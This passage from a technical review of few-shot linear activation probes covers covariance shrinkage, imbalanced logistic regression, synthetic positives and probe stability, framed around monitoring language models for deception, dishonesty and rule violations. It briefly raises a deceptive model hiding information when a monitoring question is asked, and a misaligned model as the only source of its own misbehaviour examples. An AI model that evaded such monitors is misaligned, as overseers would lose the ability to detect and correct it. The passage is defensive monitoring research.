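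Shrunken LDA also approaches the mean difference at one end, because S hardly matters once κ is large. Sadeghi and Becker measured AUROC with κ from a thousandth to a thousand times the average variance. They tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations of concept and model, the best probes had κ close to the average variance, which corresponds to γ = ½, and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

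So information about the covariance can help a great deal. But the sentiment directions alone were estimated from 1,000 labelled reviews, so the gain indicates what a few-shot probe is missing more than what shrinkage can give it.

Rescaling the activations changes which rule a probe approaches under a strong penalty. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scales each activation entry to unit variance before fitting its logistic probes. Such a penalty then brings the probe roughly to Bickel and Levina's rule, which divides the difference in means for each entry by that entry's variance.

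### Setting the penalty without validation labels

With plenty of labels, a developer would try several penalties and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. With ten labels this hardly works. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probing methods on 113 datasets with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. With two or three examples, they chose settings by training AUROC, which is nearly always perfect and so is little help in choosing a penalty. With 4 to 12, they repeatedly held out two examples and trained on the rest. If one held-out example is positive and the other negative, the AUROC of each round can only be 0 or 1, barring ties. At the smallest sizes most methods had perfect validation scores, and they used a tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

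*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* avoided the problem by copying its penalty, λ = 10, from a study of deception probes by Apollo Research, a safety lab. But the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Adding κ = 10 to every variance would turn LDA into the mean difference in Llama and have almost no effect in Gemma. Copying a value is more sensible if the activations are standardised first, as they were in the Apollo study. On raw activations from GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that λ = 1,000 was broadly the best penalty.

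Qu found that leaving the penalty at the software default lowered a logistic probe's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points in every setting, compared with choosing the penalty by cross-validation within the training examples. But two of the four tasks had 77 and 150 classes, so five examples per class meant several hundred examples for each.

For a probe with two classes and ten labels, the Ledoit–Wolf formula or a fixed multiple of the average variance seems the better choice. A developer could also pick the multiple by testing values on another concept with plenty of labels, using the same model and layer and fitting on ten examples at a time. Sadeghi and Becker found similar optima across models and concepts, which suggests that this could work, although the best multiple is probably larger with fewer labels than they used.

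### The compliance audit

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of these methods on very small training sets. It audits tools that check whether a case breaks a written rule, using cases from 20 domains, including data protection, health privacy, crypto finance and online platform policies. Each text contained a rule and a scenario. The original texts also had a field stating the outcome, such as a fine, which the researchers removed to keep the answer out of the probe's input.

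They used Llama-3.2-1B for the main tests and read the activation at the last token. In each domain they fitted the probe on 40% of the cases, used 20% to choose the layer and another 20% to set the threshold, and tested on the rest. A probe fitted on "ten pairs" therefore needed more than ten pairs in total, because choosing the layer also required labels.

The mean-difference probe reached an AUROC of 0.888 with two training pairs, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty, compared with 0.952 with all the training data. Regularised logistic regression tied or narrowly beat it at every size from 2 to 200 pairs, although the researchers had expected the mean-difference probe to have an advantage at small sizes because it has no weights to tune. With ten pairs, logistic regression did better in 15 of the 20 domains, by 0.003 on average.

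Adjusting for the covariance gave a significant gain in at most one domain. Sadhu and colleagues call the failure of LDA with shrinkage "catastrophic" when it is trained on two pairs.

That failure is likely due to how some software applies the Ledoit–Wolf formula. Qu warns that shrinking each class's covariance separately breaks down with two examples per class. The two examples deviate from their average by d and −d, which imply exactly the same covariance. The formula bases γ on how much the examples differ in the covariance they imply, so γ is zero and the probe gets no shrinkage in the case where it needs the most.

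The combined estimate has rank 2 at most. If the software uses a generalised inverse, the probe's direction can only be a mixture of the two within-class differences, which are mostly noise. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and the audit did not test it. If it is right, the failure is weak evidence about shrinkage in general, and pooling the deviations from both classes before applying the formula would avoid it.

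The task was easy, which may explain why the other methods tied. A direction fitted on the sentiment of movie reviews, with no compliance labels, reached 0.914, and even a random direction reached 0.71 once the researchers picked the best layer for it. The mean difference already reached 0.95, which left little room for a better covariance estimate to improve the score. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, where the mean difference did poorly, adjusting it helped a lot.

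Qu found both patterns in one study, which used four text-classification tasks with 2, 3, 5 or 10 examples per class. On embeddings from E5-Mistral, a model built from a language model, LDA with shrinkage beat the tuned logistic probe in all 16 settings, by 3.1 percentage points on average. Its lead over a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average was 7.1 points. On embeddings from BGE-large, which reads text in both directions, LDA with shrinkage lost to the nearest-average classifier in all 16 settings. Reducing the E5-Mistral embeddings to the same 1,024 dimensions as BGE-large did not remove LDA's advantage, so the difference seems to come from how the noise is arranged.

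Qu suggests comparing the nearest average with a tuned logistic probe in a quick pilot run. If the nearest average does much worse, adjusting for the covariance may help. This rule is plausible but untested, and a developer with ten labels would have to run the pilot on another concept.

In the audit, the choice of token mattered far more than the choice of estimator. Averaging activations over all tokens instead of using the last one lowered AUROC by 0.099, about thirty times the gap between logistic regression and the mean difference. Replacing the averages with medians, or trimming the extremes, changed AUROC by less than 0.001.

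### Choosing better features

Shrinkage towards a sphere or towards zero uses no knowledge of what the model represents. The features of a sparse autoencoder could in principle supply a better default. If the target concept matches a few of them, a probe can ignore the rest.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on their 113 datasets, which range from spotting grammatical errors to telling whether a headline ran on the front page. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how much their averages differed between the classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic probe with a penalty that favours zero weights. They then imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score, and checked whether adding the sparse-autoencoder probes to the options raised the chosen method's test AUROC.

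Adding sparse probes to the practitioner's options brought no meaningful improvement at any size from 2 to 1,024 examples, averaged over the datasets. With very few examples, the practitioner still chose sparse probes often, because the researchers broke ties in their favour. The choice of layer, however, favoured the ordinary probes, since the main tests on Gemma-2-9B used layer 20, where those probes had done best.

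Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI got better results from sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o by taking each feature's highest value over all tokens. Their probes usually beat ordinary ones that read the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the highest value, the share of datasets on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. More than half of that gain disappeared when they let the ordinary probes combine tokens too, using learned weights. Much of the benefit in their tests therefore came from looking at more tokens, not from the sparse features.

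In prompted probing, the developer adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and fits the probe on the activation at the very end, where the model is about to answer. Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI tested this on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of movie reviews. Prompted probes were broadly the most data-efficient method, and their lead over ordinary probes was widest when labels were few. They also transferred fairly well to other languages, where prompted probes trained on English text did as well as ordinary probes or better.

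Tillman and Mossing hypothesise that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. In the Gaussian example, that would move the class centres further apart relative to the noise, which helps more than almost any improvement in the estimator. With 4,096 dimensions and five examples per class, doubling the distance between the centres raises AUROC from 0.61 to 0.86. Reaching 0.86 by adding labels instead would take about 90 examples per class.

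Asking the question takes extra computation, which reduces one of the advantages of using a probe. Putting it after the text limits the extra computation, because the model can process the text once and then answer questions about several categories. A developer who uses this method should also compare the probe with the model's own answer, scored as the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". This score requires no labels, and Tillman and Mossing found that probes beat it only when they had enough training data. Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not improve the answers, and tended to make them worse for harassment and violence.

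The monitoring question could also prompt a deceptive model to hide information. An ordinary probe gives no such signal because it reads activations from the original conversation. Tillman and Mossing think their results on false answers show this is not yet a problem, but they say models with a strong incentive to collude remain untested.

### Errors that shrinkage leaves in place

All of these methods estimate the direction that separates the training classes. If that direction is wrong for the probe's purpose, estimating it more accurately does not help.

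On one dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single sparse feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Logistic regression had learned the same cue, as its score on millions of tokens of other text was highest on punctuation. Because the difference was real in the training data, there was no reason to expect any penalty to remove it.

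The compliance audit found a more serious case. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every text and refitted the probe, its AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. The probe was recognising scenarios that sound like violations, regardless of the rule. They then wrote 800 cases that cross two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label by itself. On Llama-3.2-1B, mean-difference, logistic and small neural-network probes fitted on these cases all scored between 0.50 and 0.51, so even representative examples gave the estimator no usable signal in that model. The best probe on any model they tried reached 0.67.

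Shrinkage can limit noise, but it can't restore the signal lost to random labelling mistakes. If one of five positives is really a negative and one of five negatives is really a positive, the expected difference between the class averages falls to 60% of its true size, while the noise stays the same. In the 100-dimensional example, this lowers AUROC from 0.93 to 0.84, which is what a developer would get from fewer than two correctly labelled examples per class.

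Systematic labelling mistakes change the direction the probe learns, and adding examples labelled the same way only makes the probe more confident in the error. Such mistakes can remain in widely used datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to label 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. CoLA had labelled "He will can go" as correct, for example.

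With thousands of examples, the researchers could find such errors by checking where a probe disagreed with its labels. A probe fitted on ten examples agrees with all ten, so a developer has to check the labels by reading them.

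## A few positives against thousands of negatives

Ten examples are too few to estimate how activations vary, but a developer watching for rare misbehaviour usually also has thousands of negatives. With these, the developer can estimate the average normal activation almost exactly and the covariance much more accurately. The benefit is limited because the negatives add no information about the positives.

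In a mean-difference probe, the noise in each entry of the difference has variance σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is just over 0.2σ², about the same as with ten of each. Adding any number of negatives to a balanced training set therefore reduces the noise no more than doubling both classes would. In the Gaussian example with class centres four standard deviations apart, going from five of each to ten raises AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 in 100 dimensions and from 0.61 to 0.65 in 4,096.

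The better covariance estimate can bring a larger gain. With 1,750 negatives, its rank can reach 1,749 instead of 8, so LDA can find and down-weight far more of the noisy directions. This relies on the positives varying roughly as the negatives do, and a handful of positives is too few to check this.

### Owen's limit

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, analysed logistic regression when the positives stay fixed and the number of negatives, n₋, grows without limit. The constant b falls towards minus infinity, roughly as −log n₋, because positives make up an ever smaller share of the data. The weights w usually approach a finite limit that depends on the positives only through their average.

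The equations for the best fit show why. Without a penalty, w and b have to satisfy

Σ₊(1 − p(x)) x = Σ₋ p(x) x and Σ₊(1 − p(x)) = Σ₋ p(x)

As b falls, p(x) approaches zero for nearly every example, including the positives. The factor 1 − p(x) then approaches 1 for each positive, so all positives count equally. For the negatives, p(x) becomes approximately e^(w·x + b). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels e^b and leaves

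μ₊ = E₋[x e^(w·x)] / E₋[e^(w·x)]

where μ₊ is the average of the observed positives and E₋ is the average over the distribution of negatives. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the negatives, in which those further along w count for more. Fitting the probe means finding the w that moves this weighted average onto the average positive.

If the negatives are Gaussian with mean μ₋ and covariance Σ₋, the solution is

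w = Σ₋⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is LDA with a covariance matrix taken from the negatives alone. The positives need not be Gaussian or have the same covariance.

In Owen's simplest example, the negatives follow a standard normal distribution and there is one positive, at x = 1, so the formula gives a weight of 1. The fitted weight was 1.57 with ten negatives, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000. Owen also tried real data, with six measurements for each of 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. Replacing all 608 active compounds with a single point at their average barely changed the ranking, and the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.9999.

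Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, proved that a broad family of loss functions leads to the same weights in the limit as logistic regression. They also showed that, among all distributions with the observed positive average, the classifier is optimal for the one that is hardest to tell from the negatives. In the Gaussian case, this means the classifier implicitly assumes that positives vary exactly as normal behaviour does, but around a different centre. Glasserman and Li argue that this makes it better suited to thresholds with few false alarms than to thresholds that catch nearly every positive. A safety monitor usually needs few false alarms, which favours the method, but they warn that preparing for this worst-case distribution can be too conservative if the real positives look very different from it.

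Owen suggests that a fraud team could model legitimate transactions once and then, with little computation, find new weights for each new type of fraud. A probe developer could likewise estimate μ₋ and Σ₋ once for each layer, with shrinkage, and would then need only an average activation for each new kind of misbehaviour.

### What the average leaves out

More negatives can correct for some coincidences in the positives. Suppose all three recorded lies happen to be about finance. The average positive then differs from the average negative in topic as well as honesty. If ordinary traffic varies a lot in topic, Σ₋ has a large variance along the finance direction, and its inverse reduces the probe's weight on finance. A few negatives would not give a good estimate of that variance.

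Adding negatives can't make up for a kind of misbehaviour missing from the positives. Suppose half of the deception in deployment consists of false claims and half of evasive wording, and each shifts activations in its own direction. Suppose also that the three positives are all false claims. A probe with the exact direction for false claims would detect them with an AUROC of 0.998 in the Gaussian example. It would rank evasions no better than chance, so its overall AUROC would be about 0.75, however many negatives the developer added.

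Averaging can also discard information in the positives. *Issues using Logistic Regression for Highly Imbalanced data* (Li, Adams and Bellotti, 2017) reports a simulation with 10,000 negatives around the origin and two tight groups of 50 positives on opposite sides of it. The groups cancelled out when averaged, and logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.503. Treating the two groups as separate classes raised it to 0.684.

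When positives fall into distinct clusters, Owen recommends the same approach of fitting one model per cluster and pooling the results. Owen also suggests moving outliers towards the average or removing them. This is good advice with 608 positives, but with only three, a developer can't tell whether an outlier is a fluke or the only recorded example of a second kind of misbehaviour. Removing it would discard a third of the positives.

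### How many negatives the limit requires

Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, calculated how far the fitted weight typically is from Owen's limit when the number of negatives N is large but finite. For one-dimensional Gaussian negatives with unit variance, the variance of the fitted weight around its limit is approximately

e^(z²)(z² + 1)/N

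where z is the distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of the negatives to the average positive.

At z = 3, e⁹ is about 8,103, so the variance is about 81,000/N. A standard error of 0.1 means a variance of 0.01, which requires about 8.1 million negatives. (Goldman and Zhang give a rounder 10⁸, which doesn't follow from this formula.) At z = 2 about 27,000 negatives are enough, and at z = 1 about 540. The number rises steeply because the weighted average in Owen's equation relies on negatives close to the positives, and only one standard normal value in 740 exceeds 3. In simulations with 100 to 5,000 negatives, the formula became less accurate as the average positive moved further out.

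In high dimensions, noise alone moves the average positive far from the mean of the negatives. If all d directions have equal variance, the noise in the average of n₊ positives adds about d/n₊ to z². With five positives in 100 dimensions, it adds 20, on top of any real difference between the classes. Extending the formula to this case shows that about a trillion negatives are needed for the same standard error, so unpenalised logistic regression on a few thousand conversations is far from Owen's limit. The Gaussian formula is easier to use because it needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, and with shrinkage a few thousand negatives can give useful estimates of both.

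### Where the theorem stops

Owen's theorem requires the negatives to surround the average positive, meaning that in every direction from that average, some fixed share of the negatives must lie at least a little further out. Owen gives an example that breaks this condition, with negatives spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two positives, at 0.5 and 2. The positives average 1.25, which no weighted average of numbers below 1 can reach. The fitted weight rose from 2.9 with ten negatives to 9.5 with 100,000, and was still rising. The theorem also requires that the negatives not have very heavy tails. With one positive and negatives from a Cauchy distribution, which produces frequent extreme values, the weight shrank towards zero as negatives were added.

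Activation probes usually break the first condition, at least in the samples they are fitted on. In Gemma-2-9B an activation has 3,584 entries, so 1,750 negatives lie in a flat slice of the space and can't surround any point. Probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features can break the condition even with far more data. If a feature fires on one of the positives and on none of the negatives, the average positive lies at the edge of the negatives' range, and the feature's weight can grow without limit unless the fit penalizes large weights.

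With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² added to the summed loss, the same derivation for Gaussian negatives gives

w = (Σ₋ + (λ/n₊)I)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is shrunken LDA with κ = λ/n₊, so for a given λ, a probe with fewer positives is shrunk more. Li, Adams and Bellotti found in simulations that penalised weights shrink to zero as negatives are added, and concluded that the model then makes almost no use of the data. The weights shrink this way if the penalty is set relative to the average loss per example, because the positives then contribute less and less to the loss. Even then, if the penalty is on squared weights, the shrinking weights still point along the difference between the class means, so the probe can rank cases although its probabilities are useless.

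Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied the classifier with the widest gap between the classes, which logistic regression approaches on separable data as its penalty goes to zero. As positives became rarer in their simulations, its error on new positives rose towards 100% and its error on new negatives fell towards zero. They proved that requiring a wider gap on the positives' side, a standard remedy, moves the boundary without changing its direction, so the ranking of examples, and therefore AUROC, stays the same.

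They also identified when no such remedy works. With unit variance and class centres at μ and −μ, their condition amounts to d/n₊ being much larger than |μ|⁴. The classifier then does no better than guessing, wherever the boundary is placed. The condition does not depend on the number of negatives. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions and five positives, d/n₊ is 819 and |μ|⁴ is 16, which fits the AUROC of 0.65 with unlimited negatives.

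### Copying and reweighting positives

Developers often try to correct the imbalance by discarding negatives, duplicating positives or giving positives more weight in the loss. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) analysed the first two methods for data with few features and many positives that were still a tiny fraction of the examples. The precision of the fitted weights depended on the number of positives. In simulations that went from 1,000 examples with about 20 positives to a million with about 160, the squared error of the weight fell in inverse proportion to the number of positives, not the total number of examples.

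In Wang's theory, discarding negatives doesn't reduce the precision of the estimates as long as the remaining negatives far outnumber the positives. Cutting them to about the number of positives does reduce it, as in the mean-difference calculation. Duplicating positives at random can also reduce precision, because some get more copies than others by chance. If each positive appears twice on average, the variance of the weights rises by 25% in Wang's formula.

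Giving every positive the same extra weight avoids that element of chance. But a fixed weight of ten has the same effect as ten copies of each positive, and the negatives still far outnumber those copies as more negatives are added, so Owen's limit still holds. *Issues Using Logistic Regression with Class Imbalance* (Li, Bellotti and Adams, 2019) reports that the dependence on the average alone also holds for weighted methods, which may refer to fixed weights like this one.

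The common "balanced" setting instead raises the weight on positives as negatives are added, so that each class always has half of the total weight. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, a positive gets a weight of about 175 and a negative about 0.5. The constant b therefore doesn't fall towards minus infinity, and the positives' probabilities don't go to zero. A positive to which the probe gives a low score has a larger 1 − p(x) than one with a high score, so it has more influence on the probe's fitted weights. The fit therefore depends on how the positives are arranged as well as on their average, and Owen's theorem doesn't apply.

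Balanced class weights also weaken the penalty. When λ is large, the probe's learned weights are proportional to n₊n₋/n without class weighting and to n/4 with it, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives and n is their total. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, these factors are about 5 and 439, so balancing the classes has the same effect as dividing λ by 88.

Class balancing doesn't reliably help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested it on linear probes for harmful content, whose training data was heavily imbalanced. On the BeaverTails dataset, it raised AUROC by 0.4 percentage points when the probe was used on the model it was trained on, but lowered it by 2.1 points when the probe was moved to another model. On Toxic-chat, it lowered AUROC in both cases, by 0.2 and 0.9 points.

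### Testing one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negatives help a few-shot probe. For their main task, they trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B to recognise spam in the Enron email collection, with up to 1,750 negatives. Their second task, with 340 negatives, used layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B and MASK, an honesty benchmark. MASK first uses neutral questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, to establish what the model believes. It then applies pressure, for instance by saying that the user's boss insists on a different year. The positives were answers in which the model gave in to the pressure.

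They compared 13 probe designs, including linear probes, probes on sparse-autoencoder features, attention probes that learn which tokens matter, and cosine probes that compare an activation with the average of each class. Each design was trained with ten random seeds, once with all the negatives and once with only as many negatives as positives. The test sets were half positive and half negative. They also tried the email probes on SMS spam, which the probes had not seen in training. For the five designs with the highest AUROC, using all the negatives changed the results as follows:

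| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron email | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The AUROC gains on the first two tasks are close to what the mean-difference calculation predicts, which is about 0.04 with five positives and about 0.001 with 100 positives in 100 dimensions. The match may be partly luck, because Tyagi and Heimersheim averaged over several designs and did not test a plain mean-difference probe or LDA. Still, the pattern is consistent with the extra negatives mostly removing noise from the negative average.

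Part of the gain could come from a weaker penalty rather than from the extra negatives themselves. The linear probes all used balanced class weights and the same penalty setting, so going from five negatives to 1,750 also made the penalty about 175 times weaker relative to the data. A second comparison, in which cross-validation chose the penalty, should separate the two effects. But the cross-validation used a pool of labelled examples that were not counted among the training positives, and a developer with only three positives would not have such a pool.

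### Is "reliable" the right word?

The paper's title calls the probes reliable with a handful of positives, but the claim in the discussion section is only that training useful probes from very few positives may be possible.

The table shows the five designs that turned out best for one to ten positives. A developer can't identify them in advance without labelled test data, and the choice matters. Attention probes, for example, often reached high recall when trained on balanced data but had lower AUROC when negatives dominated the training set. The figures are averages over ten seeds, so the result for a developer with one set of three positives could be better or worse.

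To test the probes only on emails that Gemma could classify, Tyagi and Heimersheim asked it whether each email was spam, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and kept the emails where it favoured the right answer. This is a sensible way to separate a probe's errors from the model's, but it also made the task easy. Asking Gemma the same question would have classified every email in the filtered test set correctly, so a good probe score there is weak evidence that probes can find what other methods miss.

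The honesty task is closer to the intended use, and there the extra negatives raised recall by 0.034 at one to ten positives, or about one more lie caught in every 30. On SMS spam they lowered recall, possibly because the extra emails taught the probe more about normal email, which helps little with text messages. The results support keeping all the negatives when there are ten or fewer positives and the probe will monitor traffic similar to its training data. They do not show that any one probe trained this way would be reliable.

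### Synthetic positives

The number of positives limits the probe, so an obvious idea is to have a language model write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure as well as wording. The model wrote them in batches of up to five and was given all the earlier ones each time. A script rejected batches with exact duplicates.

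For the five best designs, adding one synthetic email for each real one raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at 1% FPR by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 designs, two synthetic emails per real one worked best. Gains shrank or reversed when the enlarged set was 10 or 20 times the size of the original, especially when the original had very few real emails. Cosine probes got much worse, while probes on sparse-autoencoder features kept improving.

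Owen's result may explain why the number of generated examples matters. New examples shift the average of the positives, whereas exact copies don't. When the set of positives grows to 20 times its original size, 95% of the average comes from GPT-4o-mini's emails, including any stylistic habits they share. Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated emails and found some very similar to one another, so adding them would also reduce the noise in the average less than their number suggests. Cosine probes score activations directly against that average, which would explain why their performance fell most.

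The benefit must come from what GPT-4o-mini learned about spam from the many examples in its training data. We can't count on a model having learned as much about a new form of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim raise the extreme case in which only the misaligned model itself can write more examples of its misalignment, and no one can easily check their quality or variety.

Data on more common, related events can also help. Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, consider outcomes that come in stages, such as seeing an advertisement, clicking on it and buying the product. Their method fits separate weights for each step and penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring steps, so the plentiful clicks help to estimate what leads to the rare purchases. In their experiments, it could estimate rare probabilities better than logistic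 regression on the rare outcome alone. A developer might similarly use minor misstatements, which are easier to collect, to help train a probe for fabricated evidence. This would work only if the two have similar directions in the model's activations, which a developer with three examples of fabrication could check only roughly.

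## Whether another ten examples would give the same probe

Suppose two developers each collect five positive and five negative examples of the same behaviour, and each fits a probe. The probes can differ in direction, in how they rank cases, and in which cases they flag. The cosine of the angle between their weight vectors measures how close the directions are, and the correlation between their scores measures agreement in ranking. A simple measure of agreement in flagging is the share of one probe's flagged cases that the other also flags.

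Two probes can have very different directions and still rank cases almost the same way. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) are 72 degrees apart, but their scores have a correlation above 0.999 because the second entry hardly varies from case to case.

Two probes can also have the same AUROC but raise different alarms. Suppose one probe ranks two positives and two negatives in the order P1, N1, P2, N2, and another ranks them P2, N2, P1, N1. Each ranks the positive higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. If each flags its top two cases, both have 50% recall and a 50% FPR, but they flag none of the same cases.

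Two few-shot probes can perform equally well and still flag many different inputs. In the earlier Gaussian example with 100 dimensions and five examples per class, a fitted direction is about 58 degrees from the right one, and its AUROC is about 0.93. Two probes fitted on separate examples are about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.29) because their errors are unrelated. With thresholds set for a 1% FPR, each probe catches about 43% of positives, but the second catches only about half of the positives that the first does, and shares only about one in 20 of its false alarms.

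Those two probes still classify 98% of negatives the same way, because most negatives trigger neither. So when alarms are rare, agreement over all cases is a poor measure of stability, and it is better to measure agreement only on the cases that at least one probe flags.

### When a low cosine is misleading

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes to detect toxic replies by Gemma-3-1B, a small open-weight model. Each probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, fitted to its own 500 replies. The model's replies to prompts of this kind were toxic about 23% of the time, so each probe probably had a little over 100 positives, far more than a few-shot probe has. Even so, the cosines between pairs of probes ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33 and averaged 0.25. If each probe's direction is a shared part plus unrelated noise,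 an average of 0.25 means each probe is about 60 degrees from the shared part.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that the probes learned substantially different decision boundaries. The cosines alone don't establish this, because Ying and colleagues found that two probes with a cosine near zero can transfer well or poorly. Their probe for truths by definition ("a triangle has three sides") had a cosine near zero with their probe for facts about the world, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the factual data. Their probe for sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, also had a cosine near zero with the definitional probe, but it reached only 0.60 on definitional truths.

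They got much better predictions from the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. In the example with two entries, it is above 0.999 despite the 72-degree angle.

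Ying and colleagues trained probes on pairs of datasets and used the similarity of the two probes to predict how well one would do on the other's data. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. It works because a probe trained on the test domain ranks cases almost perfectly there, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must also rank well. Without a good probe to compare with, a high correlation shows only that two probes score cases similarly, and both could be detecting the wrong thing.

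The cosine of 0.25 for the toxicity probes therefore doesn't show whether they would flag the same replies. Wehner and Fritz standardised each activation entry before fitting, which removes differences in variance between single entries. But the entries are correlated, so some combinations still vary far more than others, and the plain cosine doesn't account for this.

Computing the correlation between two probes' scores requires activations but no labels. The result depends on which activations are used. In the 100-dimensional example, the correlation is 0.67 on an equal mix of positives and negatives but only 0.29 on negatives alone, because both probes usually score positives higher than negatives, which raises the correlation in the mix. The correlation on negatives is the one to use when judging whether false alarms will recur.

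### Where the differences come from

Refitting a probe can change the training examples, the test cases, the initial weights, the layer and the rounding of the activations. Papers may describe the resulting differences as variation between random seeds, but what that means depends on which of these the seed controls.

A mean-difference probe has no initial weights, so the same examples always give the same direction. Penalised logistic regression has one best solution for a given training set, and a fit that runs to completion reaches it from any starting point. The loss Wehner and Fritz use has only one minimum, so the differences between their probes must come almost entirely from the examples, and not partly from training ending in different local minima, as they suggest. In an ablation in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), changing the initial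 weights of a logistic probe made almost no difference to its variability, whereas a stronger penalty reduced it. If a paper reports that a penalised logistic probe varies by seed, the seed probably determines the examples or the split.

Initial weights matter more without a penalty. Plain gradient descent can only add combinations of the training activations to the weights. With ten examples and 8,192 weights, training therefore leaves the initial weights unchanged in at least 8,182 dimensions, where they still affect the scores of new cases. Starting the weights at zero avoids this problem, and so does a penalty if training runs long enough.

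The training loss of a non-linear probe can have many minima. Kramár and colleagues found high variance between initialisations of their Gemini probes, particularly the non-linear ones. They used all the training data at every step, so the order of the examples could not have caused this variance. Training with many seeds and keeping the probe that did best on validation data also improved their results on test data.

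The choice of layer can also change from one fit to the next if the developer bases it on only a few labels. In the compliance audit, using one layer for all 20 domains lowered AUROC by less than 0.01 compared with choosing a layer for each domain, so a developer facing a similar task could reuse a layer that works elsewhere. But a bad choice of layer can lower AUROC much more. Sadhu and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent answers to a statement and its negation. Its AUROC was 0.917 when the layer was selected using labelled cases and 0.69 when it was selected by the method itself.

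Changing the test cases makes a probe look unstable even if its weights stay the same. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 language models to tell correct answers from common misconceptions. They used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the questions in turn after training on the other four fifths. They report AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97, each with a ± value between 0.01 and 0.04. If the ± is the spread across folds, it reflects changes in both the probe and the test questions. It could also understate how much the probe would change with new data, since any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their questions. Measuring the probe's own stability requires separate training sets and one fixed test set.

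### More negatives around the same positives

Wenkmann and Garreau provide a theory for one part of the variation. A concept activation vector is the direction of a linear probe that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. Researchers use these vectors to study which concepts influence a classifier, and they usually draw new random examples for each run. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a concept could appear to influence a class in one run and have no effect in the next.

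Their theorem builds on Owen's limit for logistic regression with ever more negatives. The positives stay fixed, and the N negatives are a random sample. If w_N is the fitted weight vector and w_∞ its limit, then

√N (w_N − w_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix

The variance of the weights, summed over all entries, therefore falls as 1/N. Using ten times as many negatives cuts the variance to a tenth and the standard deviation to just under a third. For a mean-difference probe, this follows because the average of N independent negatives has variance tr(Σ₋)/N.

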